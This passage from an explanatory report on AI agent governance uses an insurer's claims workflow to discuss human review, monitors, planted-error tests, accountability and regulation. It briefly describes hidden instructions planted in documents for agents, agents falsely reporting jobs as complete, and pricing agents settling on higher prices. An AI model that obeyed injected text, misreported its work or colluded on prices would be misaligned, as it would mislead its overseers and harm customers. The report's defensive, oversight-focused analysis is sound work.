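| The intake agent writes a claim record | No | Software, plus a person who reads a random sample later | The record beside the original documents |
| The assessor approves up to 1,000 dollars | Only if the monitor objects | The monitor | The trace, the policy and earlier payments |
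| The assessor approves more, or refuses a claim | Yes | A claims handler | The proposed decision, the policy wording and any open conditions |
| Someone changes the bank details | Yes | A claims handler | The old and new details and the source of the request |
| Payments approach the storm cap | Yes, for all storm payments | The claims manager | The total so far and the payments waiting |

The 4,000-dollar garage claim would wait for a claims handler. The handler's screen should show the payment and its recipient, the clause on outbuildings, and the conflict over whether the customer renewed the cover. Each fact should link to the original document. If the policy team hasn't replied, the screen should show that instead of leaving the field out.

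Unusual runs also deserve review. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) has an agent review its own results after ten tool calls or five minutes of work, and review its adjustments after a tool fails. The insurer could use similar triggers to call in the monitor.

Any claims handler should be able to pause a claim, and the claims manager should be able to pause the payment agent. The monitor can hold a payment, but only a person should release it. It makes sense to keep these powers in the claims department. Interviews for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) suggest that sending each event to a separate governance team becomes too expensive as agents produce more events.

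The insurer can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding claims with known faults to their queue. If it adds one an hour, a reviewer who works seven hours a day will see 140 in 20 working days. If she catches 126 of them (90 per cent), her true detection rate for such faults is probably between 84 and 94 per cent.

Some planted claims should have a single fault, such as a payment larger than the quote. Others should have a fault spread over several records, such as an approval that a later message withdraws. Some should come late in a shift, after a long run of correct claims. Reviewers should know that they will be tested but not when. Software has to intercept any planted payment that a reviewer approves. The insurer also has to count how many sound claims reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

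Showing reviewers their results may help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 28 per cent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

The filter also needs testing with planted errors. In the ten-agent example, it misses 1.2 harmful actions an hour among the 582 actions it doesn't flag, so a person reading unflagged actions at random would read about 485 on average to find a harmful one.

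A reviewer who is busy for 54 minutes of every hour has almost no slack. If flagged actions arrive at random and each takes three minutes to review, the average wait is about 14 minutes. Adding one planted error an hour raises it to about 29. If the filter flags 4 per cent of actions instead of 3, 24 arrive each hour but the reviewer can clear only 20, so the queue keeps growing. A storm that tripled the original workload would leave 272 actions unreviewed after eight hours, which is nearly 14 hours of work for one person.

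When reviewers fall behind, payments that need approval should stay on hold, however long they have waited. If the software approved them after a time limit, payments would go unchecked when the agents were busiest. The insurer should stop the agents from starting more claims that need review, let small payments and reversible work continue, and call in other trained claims handlers. The handlers can take the most urgent cases first, such as a customer whose house is open to the rain. Customers will still wait longer, so the insurer has to decide before the storm season how many trained people to keep available.

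### When less review is enough

Review costs money even when the reviewer finds no errors. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. For example, if a reviewer costs 40 dollars an hour, a three-minute review costs 2 dollars. If 1 per cent of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of these, the review cost is about 222 dollars for each error caught.

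- If a wrong payment loses 2,000 dollars on average, reviewing each payment saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 18 dollars, nine times its cost.
- If a wrong claim category costs 5 dollars to correct later, reviewing each one saves 4.5 cents, far less than its cost.

Claude Code's classifier similarly doesn't check edits to files within the user's project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, most of them from one company. The developers delegated fairly small tasks, didn't have to watch the agent live, and found it easier to review the work afterwards.

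Work is easy to reverse only until other work depends on it, so even a light check has to come early. On the garage claim, software can check the incident date against the customer's form before the assessor starts, which leaves the claims handler free to look at the photographs and the quote.

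## Who is answerable for what the agents do together?

A company that deploys agents remains answerable for what they do. Within it, one named person should answer for the whole workflow, because naming an owner for each agent can leave nobody responsible for their combined result. When a customer or supplier uses its own agent, the company cannot inspect, test or stop every agent involved. The EU has binding rules for some AI systems, but the guidance that deals most directly with interacting agents is voluntary.

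### Cause, authority and responsibility

Suppose the payment agent sends $4,000 for the garage after the policy team has withdrawn its approval. The insurer must then answer three questions, and the answers may point to different people.

| Question | Possible answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the payment? | The notice of withdrawal never reached the payment agent | The trace |
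| Who authorised the agent to pay? | The head of payments, who let it pay approved claims of up to 5,000 dollars | The permission records |
| Who must answer for the mistake? | The claims manager, who runs the claims process | A list of responsibilities that the insurer drew up in advance |

Answering for a mistake means explaining it, putting it right for the customer and changing the workflow. The claims manager can do all this even if she didn't cause the mistake. The insurer may take weeks to find the cause, and sometimes no single step caused the harm. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend assigning responsibility beforehand, for example to whoever owns a system or approves its actions.

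To assign legal liability, the law normally traces harm to a person or organisation with obligations. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. If they all belong to the insurer, the customer can complain to the insurer no matter which agent failed.

### An owner for the workflow

Suppose each of the insurer's three agents has an owner, but nobody is responsible for the agents' combined payout. After a storm, the owners can show that each agent stayed within its limits, even though the total exceeds the storm cap.

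Agents can also have conflicting goals. In an example from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold to protect revenue. Either agent's owner could change its instructions, but someone with authority over both owners has to decide which goal comes first.

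IMDA also describes how the professional services firm PwC divides responsibility for a system in Singapore in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. The roles cover the system as a whole. A use case owner answers for whether the system suits its purpose and whether people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls and access. The developers maintain the prompts and tools and watch for changes to the models, and the staff who use the drafts check and approve them. The agents only write drafts, and IMDA gives no results. The example therefore doesn't show how well the arrangement would work for agents that pay out money.

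The insurer could divide responsibility like this:

| Responsibility | Who answers for it | What that person decides | What that person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claims process, from form to payment | Claims manager | Which claims the agents may handle and when the results are good enough | The whole workflow |
| Intake agent | Head of customer service | Its prompt, tools and tests | That agent |
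| Assessor | Senior claims handler | Its prompt, tools and tests | That agent |
| Payment agent | Head of payments | Its payment limit, tools and tests | That agent |
| Shared rules, such as the storm cap | Finance director | The size of the cap and any exceptions | All payments |
| Handoffs, the ledger and the logs | Head of engineering | The format of records and the timing of software changes | Any software change |

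The claims manager needs authority over the agents' owners within the workflow. For instance, if the assessor needs the source of each document, the manager must be able to require the head of customer service to add it to the intake record. Otherwise she would be answerable for a fault she couldn't fix.

She shouldn't be able to raise the storm cap alone, because her department may face pressure to settle claims quickly. She needs a deputy who can also stop the workflow, since a storm may arrive at night.

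### Three levels of shared governance

All of this assumes that the insurer controls every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Level | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
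| Federated governance | Several organisations together, or a platform that they all join | The agreement and the systems they share | Each organisation can stop its own; a platform may suspend others |
| Open environment | Nobody has authority over all the agents | Claims that an agent can prove, or no trust at all | Each organisation can stop only its own |

The insurer's three agents are at the **singular governance** level. They would stay there even if an outside supplier ran the assessor for the insurer, because Reid and colleagues treat the supplier and the insurer as jointly deploying one agent.

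Under federated governance, the participating organisations sign an agreement on matters such as conduct, disputes and liability, and share infrastructure, which may include message formats, identity checks and monitoring. Their interests may conflict, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's, or coincide. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, for example, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Departments of one company can also count as separate organisations, so two that each govern their own agents may need an agreement too.

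In an open environment, a company can't assume it knows who is behind another agent, what that agent's goals are, or even whether it is dealing with an agent or a person. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A hundred favourable reviews of an agent could therefore all come from its owner.

Reid and colleagues say that a company operating in an open environment can either restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or adopt voluntary standards that let agents prove who they represent. The second approach depends on public infrastructure that is still largely immature, though payment systems are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

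The level depends on where a company deploys its agents, not on how capable they are. The risks also accumulate, so an insurer that deals with outside agents still has to manage the risks from its own.

### When the claimant or the repair shop uses an agent

The insurer can move to another level without changing anything itself. The customer might ask an agent in her web browser to file the garage claim. The agent may fill in the ordinary form, and the insurer can't force it to disclose that it isn't a person. If she has logged in and the insurer can rely on her to follow its terms of use, Reid and colleagues would call this federated governance. They give Allianz's Nemo as an example. If the insurer can't rely on her to do so, it is in an open environment.

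Now suppose the repair shop's agent sends quotes and receives approvals under a contract with the insurer. The insurer loses several controls that it has over its own agents:

| Control | What the insurer can do with the shop's agent | Partial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full trace | See only the messages that the two sides exchange | Each side signs its own logs and shares them after an incident |
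| Test the whole workflow | Test its own agents against an imitation of the shop's agent | Joint tests in a shared sandbox |
| Change prompts and permissions | Ask the shop to change them | Rules of conduct in the contract |
| Stop the agent | Refuse its messages | A right to suspend the shop from the scheme |
| Reverse an action | Ask the shop to agree | A cancellation period and a procedure for disputes |

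A shared message format doesn't remove the need for these agreements. Suppose the insurer's agent marks the repair "approved", meaning that the policy covers the damage but the price is still open. The shop's agent takes this as an order and buys the timber. The value was valid and in the right field, but the two agents understood it differently. The contract should define "approved". Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms before a deal becomes binding. In this case, doing so would have shown that they hadn't agreed a price.

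Signed logs would help to settle the dispute, but a signature shows only that the shop vouches for its record, not that the record is true. An agent may report a job as complete when it isn't, so the insurer still needs photographs or an inspection before it pays.

Even an internal mistake becomes harder to correct once another company has relied on it. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers, then realises during the negotiation that it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller now has a deal, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

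Without a contract, the insurer has even less to rely on. A claimant's agent might pass on a document containing hidden instructions for the insurer's agents. One risk assessment counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours. The insurer can still treat everything it receives as data, not instructions, keep the intake agent's permissions narrow, and have a person approve large payments. Under the policy, it can also hold the claimant to the truth of her claim, but the policy may not cover what her agent can agree to on her behalf.

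Some harms appear only across many companies. If most repair shops used pricing agents, their quotes could settle at a high level without any messages between them, because each agent would learn that cutting its price gained it nothing. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing software. That software didn't use LLMs, but LLM agents have behaved similarly in simulations. The shop owners would not have ordered the higher prices but would all benefit from them, so they would have little reason to report the problem. The insurer could look for it by comparing quotes from many shops over time.

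### What law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act places binding duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, manage its input data and keep logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

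The people who oversee the system need "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A claims handler who could spot a wrong payout but had no authority to stop it would probably not meet this standard.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the revised dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. As adopted in 2024, Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims for damaged property, so the garage claim may fall outside these duties, though other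 laws still apply to it.

Article 26 refers to AI systems and has no separate rule for agents that interact. If the insurer treated its three agents as one system, it would have to monitor the whole workflow, but if it treated them as three, it could monitor each one and still miss a breach of the storm cap. The article also doesn't require a single owner for the business process.

Singapore's framework addresses interacting agents directly, but it is guidance. The ministry's January announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says that the framework recommends measures to reduce risk. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added a section on multi-agent risks. The section warns that agents may misunderstand one another, pursue conflicting goals or settle on higher prices. It also warns of "agent sprawl", where a company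 creates agents without keeping central track of them.

The framework recommends dividing responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, and setting out suppliers' obligations in contracts. If a supplier won't provide enough information or control, the company should consider another supplier or give the agent a smaller job. It also recommends testing the entire workflow and the multi-agent system as a whole, according to *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of the January version by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

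Companies can also adopt standards. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires companies that adopt it to log the full chain of agents' actions. The standard also discusses tamper-evident logs for agents that act for different people within one organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles and risk assessments. An auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, but certification doesn't show that a particular group of agents works safely together.

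| Text | Binding? | Does it address interacting agents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No separate rule |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes, including tests of the whole system |
| AIUC-1 | Only if a contract requires it | Partly, through logs that follow the work from agent to agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if a contract requires it | No; it covers the organisation's management of AI in general |

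The insurer could make a voluntary standard binding on its repair shops by contract. A shop that then failed to keep the required logs would breach its contract, even if it had broken no law.

### Can companies extend the controls they already have?

IMDA regards the risks of agents as familiar software and LLM risks in new forms, and says existing principles still apply once companies adapt them. It adds that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create different kinds of risk. Reid and colleagues argue that groups of agents need a fundamentally different approach from single agents, but agree that many ordinary controls carry over, such as minimum permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers.

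Separation of duties carries over only partly from employees to agents. The insurer can stop its assessor from sending money and its payment agent from approving claims. But agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so separate permissions don't guarantee an independent check.

Supplier checks have a similar weakness. The insurer can examine a repair shop's agent before signing a contract, but the shop may switch to another model the next day. The contract would have to require notice of such changes and allow the insurer to test the agent again.

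Some existing controls are too slow for agents. Suppose a claims handler overpays by 100 dollars on each of 30 claims a day. A check at the end of the day would reveal a loss of 3,000 dollars. An agent that makes the same mistake every ten seconds would lose 288,000 dollars in eight hours. The insurer could use software to enforce an hourly limit on total payments. Stock exchanges already use a similar control when they halt trading after sharp price movements.

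Ten copies of an assessor will tend to misread a clause in the same way, while ten employees would usually make different mistakes. But employees can also share an error if they all follow a faulty manual, so the problem is not entirely new. With copies, one correction can fix all of them. The insurer can reduce the risk of shared errors by updating one copy first and checking its decisions before updating the rest.

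Personal liability is harder to replace. An employee may refuse to approve a suspicious claim for fear of losing her job, but an agent can't be punished or held to account. The insurer can still hold the agent's owner responsible, which gives the owner a reason to set sensible limits in advance, but the owner isn't there when the agent makes each payment.

In an open environment, even this may fail, because an agent that cheats can return under a new identity with no traceable owner. The case for new institutions is strongest here. Countries have built such institutions for aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because countries agreed on common rules. Agents have no equivalent yet. Reid and colleagues note that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents, and that no single operator can halt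 a failure that spreads across several platforms.

Traditional risk assessment also works poorly for agents with a broad range of tasks, because it requires a company to list a system's activities before approving it. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do. Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives: approving each plan an agent makes, or giving the agent more responsibility as it proves reliable, as with an apprentice. Approving every plan could overwhelm the reviewers. The apprentice approach avoids this, but a person would still have to answer for the agent's mistakes, even after a long record of good work.
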